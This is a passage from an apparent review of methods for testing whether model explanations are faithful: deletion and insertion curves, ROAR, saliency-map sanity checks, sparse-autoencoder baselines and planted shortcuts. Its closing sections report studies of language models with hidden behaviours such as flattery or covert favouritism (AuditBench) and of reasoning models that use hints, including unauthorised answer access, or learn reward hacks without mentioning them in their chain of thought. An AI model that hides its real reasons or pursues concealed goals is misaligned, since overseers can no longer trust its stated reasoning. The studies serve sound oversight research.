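In the three-feature example, deleting the features in the order C, B, A takes the score from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.45 and then 0.1. The area under straight lines joining these points is 0.48. The order A, B, C gives scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and an area of 0.50. The insertion areas are 0.50 for C first and 0.48 for A first. C therefore comes out slightly ahead on both curves. The margin is small because the curves average over removals of one feature, where C looks much better, and removals of two, where A does, and these large differences almost cancel out.

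Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement. Earlier researchers had often checked whether an explanation marked the object that people had outlined. But a model might recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. An explanation that marked the road would then describe the model accurately but fail this check.

The test still depends on what replaces the missing pixels. If pixels appear on a plain background and the visible region is oval, the model may classify it as a balloon. Blurring the missing pixels instead reduces this problem, so Petsiuk and colleagues did this for insertion. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

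According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion curve favours sharp maps that concentrate on a few places, while the insertion curve favours spread-out maps that include useful secondary details. The RISE attribution method did best on insertion, and the paper's own method did best on deletion. The paper prefers deletion as a test because the early steps stay close to the real image, whereas its version of insertion starts from a black image.

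### Checking the numbers as well as the order

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, also test whether the attributions track the size of the model's response. They repeatedly pick a random set S of features, all sets having the same size, and replace those features with baseline values. Their measure, which later researchers call faithfulness correlation, is

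corr ( Σ φᵢ over i in S , f(x) − f(x without S) )

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. A value of 1 means that the summed attributions rise in exact proportion to the drop in the score, apart from a constant. Large inputs have too many possible sets to try them all, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may give an inaccurate estimate.

The size of the sets can matter enormously. Give A, B and C attributions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which are exactly the drops from removing each one alone. With sets of one feature, the correlation is 1. With sets of two, the attributions add up as follows:

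| Features removed | Sum of attributions | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The correlation for the same explanation of the same output has now dropped from a perfect score to about −0.95, which is nearly the worst possible.

Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every attribution changes nothing. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error itself:

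infidelity = E [ ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is a random change to the input, Σ Iᵢφᵢ is the change in score that the attributions predict, and E is the average over many such changes. Lower infidelity is better. If each present feature has the value 1 and the experimenter removes one feature at a time, the attributions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 have zero infidelity. Doubling the attributions raises the infidelity to 0.07.

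Yeh and colleagues let the user choose the input change I, and they proved that the best attribution method depends on this choice. If I is a tiny change to one feature, the best explanation is the gradient. If I removes one feature at a time, the best is occlusion, which gives each feature the drop in output caused by removing it. With a certain weighting over sets of features, Shapley values are best.

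This also explains some of the disagreement among attribution methods, which Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem". For the three-feature model, occlusion gives A, B and C the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, while their Shapley values are about 0.27, 0.24 and 0.29. C is four times as important as A under occlusion, but the two are almost equal under Shapley values. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader who sees only "importance of A" can't tell which was measured.

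Researchers sometimes also measure stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A stable explanation can still be inaccurate because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, an explanation that never changes is as stable as possible, whatever the model does.

### The problem of unfamiliar inputs

All these measures are valid only if a drop in the score reflects how much the model relied on the missing features. But a photograph with patches greyed out is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the score may drop simply because the model handles such images badly.

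Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers from scratch on images altered in the same way, and these were right 63.53% of the time. The remaining pixels evidently held most of the information needed to name the object, so the original classifier failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

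A steep deletion curve is weak evidence by itself, because even random deletion can produce one. Comparing each method with random deletion helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because two explanations can leave gaps of different shapes, and one shape may differ more from the model's training data than the other.

### Removing features and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

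1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the most important pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times, and do the same for other percentages.

The new model was trained on images with holes, so test images with holes now resemble its training data. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the missing pixels must have held information that the other pixels lacked. By this test, three standard methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

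But ROAR scores a series of new models instead of the one being explained. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, its results therefore reflect which features matter in the data set more than which ones matter to the original model. In the earlier example, the lender's model uses only home ownership, but the lender's records show that exactly the same people have savings. If an experimenter removes home ownership and retrains, the new model can use savings instead and will be just as accurate. A true explanation that names home ownership therefore gets the same ROAR result as a false one that names savings.

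Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one, but argue that a large fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original used the removed pixels. They also note that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone, and that removing different percentages of the pixels can reveal this as a sudden drop. In the lender's case, a sudden drop would show that home ownership and savings are interchangeable in the records, but not which one the lender's model uses.

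Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the difference by fitting a linear model to artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They then tested the worst ranking they could devise, which put the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone. They concluded that ROAR had correctly shown that the ranking was bad.

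The ranking was a bad guide to which features are informative in the data, but it may not have been a bad explanation of the fitted model. The paper's formula for generating the data adds the same source of noise to all 16 features, and a least-squares model will use the 12 uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the other four. Those 12 features are like the room temperature in the fever detector described earlier. Deleting them ruins the original model's calculation, but retraining hides the damage.

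Retraining creates another problem because the new model can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. If the removed pixels always match the shape of a bird in the image exactly, their outline may be enough to identify the species. ROAD, a later variant of ROAR, removes pixels differently to reduce such effects.

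### Blurry maps that score well

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a flaw that affects both versions. They blurred attribution maps from various methods. Blurring uses only the map, not the model or the image, so it cannot add information about the model, according to a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Yet in the 2026 version of the paper, blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD result in 78 of 81.

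Song and colleagues also proved that a map can get a better ROAR result while containing no information about the model. In their example, each input is two coin tosses, and the correct label is always the result of the first. One map marks whichever of the two tosses is important to the model, and another always marks the first toss. Removing the toss marked by the second map always removes the information needed to predict the label, while removing the toss marked by the first map does so only half the time. The second map therefore gets the better result, although it would be the same for every model.

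With real images, the shape of the removed area seems to be the main cause. Song and colleagues removed a randomly chosen half of each photograph in a set of bird images. The retrained model's accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered, because neighbouring pixels supplied the missing details, but only 28% when the same total area was removed as a single rectangle. Neither choice depended on the model, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation.

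*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that two methods with smooth maps slightly outperformed its own method on ROAR. Smoothing the maps from its own method closed the gap.

The count of 76 out of 81 shows the direction of the differences but not their size, and Song and colleagues say that some were small. Their experiments also cover only images, where neighbouring features tend to carry similar information. They urge caution with ROAR, without asking researchers to give it up, and recommend reporting how blurry each method's maps are alongside its results.

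### Newer tests that keep the original model

Other researchers keep the original model and try to make gentler or more realistic changes. Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares of an image instead of scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels largely reveal the value of a single missing one. Bhatt and colleagues mention work that uses generative models to learn replacements for missing features. A realistic replacement makes the input less strange, but it also adds new content that may affect the model's output.

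*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a test that changes features without removing them. It changes the feature with the largest attribution, then changes the feature with the smallest attribution by the same amount, and counts how often the first change moves the prediction more. The test is lenient because an explanation can pass it and still rank all the features between the top and bottom ones in the wrong order.

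A stricter test in the same work compares models that perform about equally well on the same task. If one model is explained as relying mainly on home ownership and another as relying mainly on savings, then changing home ownership should affect the first model more than the second, and changing savings should affect the second more than the first. Unlike ROAR, this test can catch an explanation that is right about the data but wrong about the model. It requires inputs in which one feature changes without the other, so an experimenter may still have to create an applicant unlike any in the records.

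### How far the measures agree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed a method from psychology, where researchers check whether a test gives consistent results before they trust it. They trained one image classifier and used four attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, to explain its outputs on 10,000 test images. They also included an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the model and so should score badly on any good measure of explanation accuracy.

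One of the measures they tested was the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x after k removals) ], for k from 0 to L

This measure is the average drop in the score over L steps of deletion. A high value is good when the most important pixels are deleted first, and a low value is good when the least important are deleted first, because deleting those should hardly change the score. They also tested the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of changing that pixel alone.

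The results depended heavily on details that most readers of a paper would overlook:

- Removing the most important pixels first put SHAP and a gradient-based method at the top. Removing the least important first put SHAP third of five and the gradient-based method last, while the edge detector was among the best.
- When the experimenters filled the gaps with the average colour, the gradient-based method came first. When they used random colours, SHAP did.
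- The single-pixel correlation had almost no relationship with AOPC for some methods. Across images, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34.
- No measure ranked the methods consistently from one image to the next. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, the highest value was 0.48. Psychologists often consider anything under 0.65 unreliable.

The edge detector scored well on this measure because of a property of photographs. It marks large areas of flat colour as unimportant, and painting over a patch of sky with an average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

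Tomsett and colleagues used a single model and a data set of tiny images, and they present their results as proof that the measures can be unreliable, not that they always are. Measures sometimes agree. *CID* (2025) compares a new attribution method, also called CID, with three others. CID had the best comprehensiveness on diabetes data and tied with LIME for first place on heart disease data, and the sufficiency results were similar. But the method's inventors ran this comparison on only two small data sets, and CID's margin still differed between them.

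Later work has mostly reinforced the warning. Brian Barr and colleagues published *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* in 2023. *XAI-Units* (2025) says that such measures usually give only a rough comparison of methods, because the correct attributions are unknown. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that no single measure is enough for all tasks. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

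### Do the measures disagree because they ask different questions?

Some researchers have drawn harsher conclusions. Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) wrote that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Steve Azzolin and colleagues (2025) questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for some networks that process graphs.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue instead that the measures disagree mainly because they test different claims. An explanation that highlights a feature could mean that the model needed the feature, or that the feature was enough to produce the answer. Requiring only that an explanation be accurate leaves open which of these claims to check.

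They show that three choices define a measure of this kind: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In their notation,

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

where e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's score. The distribution ν supplies the comparisons ω, the rule ℓ judges the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the judgements, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight known measures from these parts, in such a way that each one ranks explanations exactly as the original does:

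| Measure | Comparison | Good result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | apply random changes | attributions predict the change in score | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | replace random sets of one size | larger sums go with larger drops | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | delete the highlight | score drops | one comparison |
| AOPC | remove top features step by step | score drops early | average |
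| PGI | disturb the top features | score moves in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | keep only the highlight | score stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion | restore top features step by step | score recovers early | average |
| PGU | disturb all the other features | score hardly moves | average |

PGI and PGU, the "prediction gaps" on important and unimportant features, come from OpenXAI, a 2022 set of tests. They add random noise to numerical features instead of removing anything. ROAR doesn't fit this category because it changes the model as well as the input.

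Shanklin and colleagues also proved that the conflict can't be blamed on badly behaved models. They constructed a model with four features whose score never falls when a feature is added, and three attributions for the same output. The scores run from 0 to 20:

| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
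| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution method scores best on each measure. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness columns show results for the two features with the largest attributions. Every number is exact and computed without sampling, so more data would not reduce the disagreement between the measures.

They conclude that the intended use has to determine the choice of test. With the three-feature model, an engineer who plans to stop collecting C needs to know what happens without it, so comprehensiveness is the right test. A reviewer who will read only the highlighted part of a file needs to know whether that part supports the answer, so sufficiency is the right test. Someone who will use the attributions to forecast changes in the score should measure infidelity, using the kinds of input change they expect to see. Real uses can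 be less clear-cut. In the case that Shanklin and colleagues examine, notices to people who were refused credit, the intended use determines some of the choices and leaves others open.

Shanklin and colleagues convincingly explain why comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict. They also argue that the eight measures share one standard of accuracy, the model's scores on altered inputs, but this agreement partly follows from their framework, which admits only measures that use those scores. Someone who thinks an accurate explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject that standard. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion may hold only for the kinds of measure they consider.

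They also argue that the measures can't be imperfect gauges of one quantity, because each formula defines a different quantity exactly. But imperfect gauges can have exact formulas too. For example, doctors can estimate body fat from waist size or from height and weight. The two formulas differ, but both are meant to estimate body fat, and either may be wrong.

Some of the failures in this section are errors whatever the intended use, such as a test that rewards blurring a map or gives the highest scores to an edge detector that doesn't use the model. The choice of replacement value can be either an error or a legitimate part of the question, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing a refused applicant with an approved one answers a real question, but few people care whether the missing pixels in a photograph were grey or randomly coloured. If the choice between those pixel colours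 reverses a ranking, the ranking is unreliable.

A researcher should therefore state the claim being tested, choose a measure that fits it, and then vary the details that ought not to matter, such as the fill colour or the random sample. A ranking that stays the same under these changes can still be wrong, and researchers can detect this only by testing the measures on models whose basis for each output is already known.

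## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known

Researchers can build or alter a model so that they know what drives its output, then check whether an explanation identifies it correctly. *XAI-Units* does this with small models whose formulas give the correct attribution for each feature, relative to a chosen baseline. Other researchers use ordinary networks and either destroy what a network has learned or train it to learn something specific.

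Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, count an explanation as correct if it names what influences the model's output, even if the model relies on the wrong things. If an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, a correct explanation names the tag.

### Randomising what a model has learned

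In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes an input. Replacing the weights with random numbers leaves the network unable to recognise anything, so an accurate explanation of its output should change. The test only requires knowing that the trained and randomised networks work differently, so researchers can run it without a correct map for comparison.

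The main test subject was Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs. It passes each image through a long series of layers. Starting with the layers nearest the output, Adebayo and colleagues randomised its weights in 17 stages until no learned weights remained. At each stage they computed new maps for the same images and measured how similar these were to the original maps. In a separate version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact. The methods differed greatly:

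- Plain gradients changed substantially. So did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight whole regions.
- Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided BackProp computes a gradient but discards negative values along the way, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by GradCAM's.
- Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions had lost almost all resemblance to the original as soon as the top layers were random.

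Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between that pixel and a baseline, so the image can remain visible in the map regardless of what the network does. If the image shows a bird, a viewer could easily take the bird's appearance in the map as evidence that the network had detected it.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which is possible only by memorising them. On new images the networks did no better than chance. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look sensible to a reader. If a map stays the same when a network is trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

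The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which Tomsett and colleagues later used as a control. The 2018 paper shows why this happens in a very simple network. The gradient at a pixel depends on which units respond around it, and that pattern is the same across a flat area but changes at an edge. Even random weights can therefore produce a map that traces the object.

### Objections to the randomisation test

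In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images affected these results. When the image is a handwritten digit, a trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may respond to it too because the image contains nothing else. The two networks' saliency maps could therefore be similar and both be correct.

They designed tasks that would distinguish the trained network from the untrained one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, but only one photograph determined the label. Guided BackProp now gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks, and for the trained network it highlighted the espresso. This disproves the claim that the method ignores the model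 altogether. But it doesn't help someone looking at a Guided BackProp map of an ordinary photograph, since an untrained network would have produced nearly the same map.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

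where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated random noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Pure noise therefore passes the test almost perfectly, and a noisy method has an advantage over a smooth one.

Their other objection is to the order of randomisation, which began with the later layers. Suppose the early layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake. The later layers then can't respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random, and an accurate map should leave the lake blank in both cases. Some similarity between the maps is therefore expected, and a method could reduce it only by becoming less accurate. This explains the similar maps in the early stages of the 2018 experiment, but not why Guided BackProp's maps stayed similar when every layer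 was random.

Binder and colleagues also found that Guided BackProp clearly outperformed plain gradients in tests that covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. This is weaker evidence for Guided BackProp than it seems, because an edge detector can also do well on some tests of this kind.

Neither group of critics disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. The test is best used to flag suspect methods, and researchers now tend to use it that way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's shortcomings and reports it as one diagnostic among several, even though one of the paper's own methods gave almost identical maps after the last three layers were randomized.

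### Random baselines for language models

The same check has exposed a problem with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying the inside of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept the model uses. A second language model then describes each feature, and a score measures how well the description identifies the text that activates the feature.

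*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with up to about 7 billion weights and to copies with random weights. The features' automated interpretability scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. But most features in the random copies responded to only one or a few words, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety. A high score shows that a feature is easy to describe, which is true even of a feature that only detects the word "the".

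Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, went further by generating artificial activity from 3,200 features they had chosen. About 20 were active at a time, and some were much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, chiefly the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Like a surrogate model, an autoencoder can reproduce the numbers without finding what produced them.

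Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders on a real language model with versions whose key parts they had fixed at random values or kept close to random. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On a test that edits the model through its features, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Such scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts, although they don't rule it out.

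### Forcing a model to use a planted shortcut

Randomisation shows whether an explanation depends on the model, but an explanation that does can still be wrong. A more demanding test is to plant a shortcut in the training data. An experimenter might add a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer, train a model, and see whether the explanation highlights the watermark.

The model may not use the watermark, however, because it can also learn to recognise cancer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this flaw in an earlier experiment with images of dogs and birds in which the background also identified the animal. A model trained on those images did well when shown only the animal, only the background, or both, so nobody knew which it was using. The experiment's designers had nevertheless assumed that a correct map would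 highlight only the background.

They solve this by making the original content useless for predicting the label. For a task with two possible labels, they keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then add the planted mark to every image whose resulting label is positive. A model that does not use the mark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, that is 50%, the same as guessing, so a model that is right 95% of the time must be using the mark.

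Zhou and colleagues trained 100 such models on pairs of bird species that are hard to tell apart. The planted change was a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or colour. About 70 models exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these, nearly all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered area. None of the five methods they tested achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, but when the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed only 69% of the attribution there on average, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

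The maps were often worse for images without a watermark. The model classifies these images by the watermark's absence, and a method that hides parts of the image can easily cover up a watermark but can't easily create one. The explanation for a negative X-ray result could therefore be more misleading than the explanation for a positive one.

Attention weights did badly on a similar test with text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model got over 97% right, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

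### When nobody knows what to look for

The researchers in these experiments knew where the shortcut was, but an engineer checking a real model usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if no shortcut moved more than 10%.

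For the hand X-rays, each map received a score for its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The flawed model's maps for tagged images scored between 0.65 and 0.81 across the four attribution methods, so they did point to the tag. But the sound model's maps also scored between 0.46 and 0.61, although that model didn't use the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on it. None of the methods reliably showed when a model relied on the blur.

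If the engineer looks only at images without a tag, the map has no tag to highlight. For three of the methods, the flawed model's maps looked rather different from the sound model's on such images, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer with only one model can't make this comparison, and the difference doesn't show what is wrong.

The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants were told to watch for shortcuts. The median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), were:

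| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (highlighted pixels) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (importance of named concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. TCAV requires the user to name the concepts to test, so it works best for someone who already suspects the shortcut. Even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered the median for the flawed model by a point compared with the sound one. The explanations made people hesitate, but didn't lead them to reject the model.

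*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Newer methods look for patterns across many images or models. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models over a whole data set.

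*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies models that take both an image and a text, and measures how much each contributes to the output. In a set of chest X-rays with reports, the text normally contributed more, but a planted hospital mark raised the image's share to 77.7%. The method flags cases that depart from the model's usual pattern. It caught every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms, but was tested on groups of at most 15 inputs. It also needs examples of normal behaviour for comparison, so if nearly all the available data contained the shortcut, relying on it would look normal.

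### Benchmarks with a calculated answer

Researchers can plant a shortcut to test whether an explanation identifies one known cause, but to grade every number in an attribution, they need a correct value for each feature. The FunnyBirds benchmark provides these values using computer-drawn birds with parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The correct importance of a part is the drop in the model's score when an experimenter removes that part. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing one doesn't create an unfamiliar kind of image, as adding grey patches does for an ordinary classifier.

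Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this design to silhouettes, sequences of numbers traced from the birds' outlines, and tables. In the tables, each feature has evenly spaced values, and its correct importance is the change in the model's output when the feature's value falls by one step. They tested nine explanation methods and reported significant limitations.

Part of that result depends on how the benchmark defines importance. For the lender who accepts either a steady income or a guarantor, the benchmark would give each feature a "correct" importance of zero, so it would score SHAP lower for giving each a half, although SHAP made no error. A planted shortcut that accounts for nearly all of a model's accuracy avoids this problem, because any reasonable definition should count it as important.

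*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and trains a separate model each time. As models come to rely more on the block, the attributions for real concepts should shrink. This tests whether an explanation reflects how much a model relies on the block, without requiring exact correct values for the attributions.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

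Medical researchers often judge a map by whether it highlights the region an expert would. *Deep Mining Generation of Lung Cancer Malignancy Models from Chest X-ray Images* compares GradCAM maps with boxes a radiologist drew around signs of disease, and reports good agreement, including for small nodules that are hard to locate. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference* measures the overlap between the peaks of its maps and expert-marked regions in chest X-rays. The overlap varied substantially across five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

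An explanation that matches human annotations is plausible but not necessarily accurate. A map might highlight the diseased part of a lung because the method tends to highlight strong edges, even though the model relied on a hospital tag. An accurate map of that model would highlight the tag and score badly against the region a radiologist marked. A low score can therefore result from a bad map or a bad model, and a high score doesn't rule out either. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that, in text, the words people mark as evidence can't establish what a model relied on, but planted words can once the experimenter has verified that the model uses them.

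Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, showed how far the two can separate. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and planted a coloured square, a telltale background or a tint over the whole image. They then tried several ways of training models to rely on the clothes:

- Training the maps to highlight the clothes raised the share of attribution inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer predicted the answer, accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average.
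- Training on images with everything except the clothes removed improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, though it did less for the maps.

In one case that combined several of these techniques, the model relied more on the clothes than before, and the maps highlighted them much more. But the maps had become less accurate according to a test that alters the image. The original maps had scored well because they correctly highlighted the coloured square. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training changed the explanation more than it changed the model.

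Agreement with experts is informative about a model if researchers already know which image regions the model uses. *MedicalPatchNet*, a chest X-ray classifier, scores each patch of the image separately and averages the scores, so each patch's contribution is known exactly. If a high-scoring patch lies outside the radiologist's box, the map of patch scores is still accurate for that patch, and the mismatch is a reason to examine the model. But the map can't show what within the patch raised the score.

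### From planted shortcuts to ordinary models

A method that misses a shortcut on which a model depends almost entirely is unlikely to be reliable when a model combines many weaker clues. Success is harder to generalise from, because a watermark is compact and visible, while a natural shortcut may be neither. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner, which may leave subtle traces all over an image. Of the shortcuts they planted, blur was the most similar to this, and the explanations they tested handled it worst. People can also build models whose explanations conceal what drives them, so a method that succeeds on honestly built models may fail on these.

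*AttributionLab* (2023) concedes that artificial settings may look primitive, but defends them as a way to test methods before anyone deploys them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that before analysing a real model, developers train a similar one that is guaranteed to use a known feature, and check that their chosen method finds it. An engineer who already suspects that a model relies on a particular tag can add the tag to some X-rays and see whether the model's output changes. Explanations would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody suspects, but the evidence that they work is weakest there.

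How an experimenter plants a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Asking the models about the behaviour does not reveal it. An automated investigator found it more easily in models that learned it from documents than in models that learned it from demonstrations, and further training against disclosing it made it even harder to find. A success rate from one kind of planted behaviour may therefore not hold for another, or for behaviour that nobody intended a model to learn.

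## Behavioural tests of language models' self-explanations

An experimenter can test a language model's prose explanation of an answer by planting a cause, as with the watermarked X-rays, and checking whether the explanation mentions it. This works even though the explanation gives no numbers to compare with a formula.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased the prompt (the text a model receives), for example by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options of a multiple-choice question. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), the bias could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning. The model then produced reasons for an answer that the bias had caused, much as people in the choice blindness experiments gave reasons for choices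 they had not made.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

In April 2025, Anthropic published a version of this test for two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and some of the hints were deliberately wrong. In one kind of hint, they attributed an answer to a Stanford professor. In another, they put the answer in fake metadata attached to the question. In a third, they told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer and could decide whether to use it. After checking that the models used the hints, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought mentioned them.

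On average across the kinds of hint, when the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers suspected that the questions were too easy. A model that needs its chain of thought to solve a problem might put more of its real reasons there. So they trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it for correct answers. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the mention rate rose by 63% in relative terms before levelling off at 28%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose by 41% and levelled off at 20%.

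In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that hints in the prompts pointed to. The model learned to do this on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the question asks what increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish, which is wrong. The model argues for fish at length without mentioning the hint, so a reader would think it had made a mistake about nutrition.

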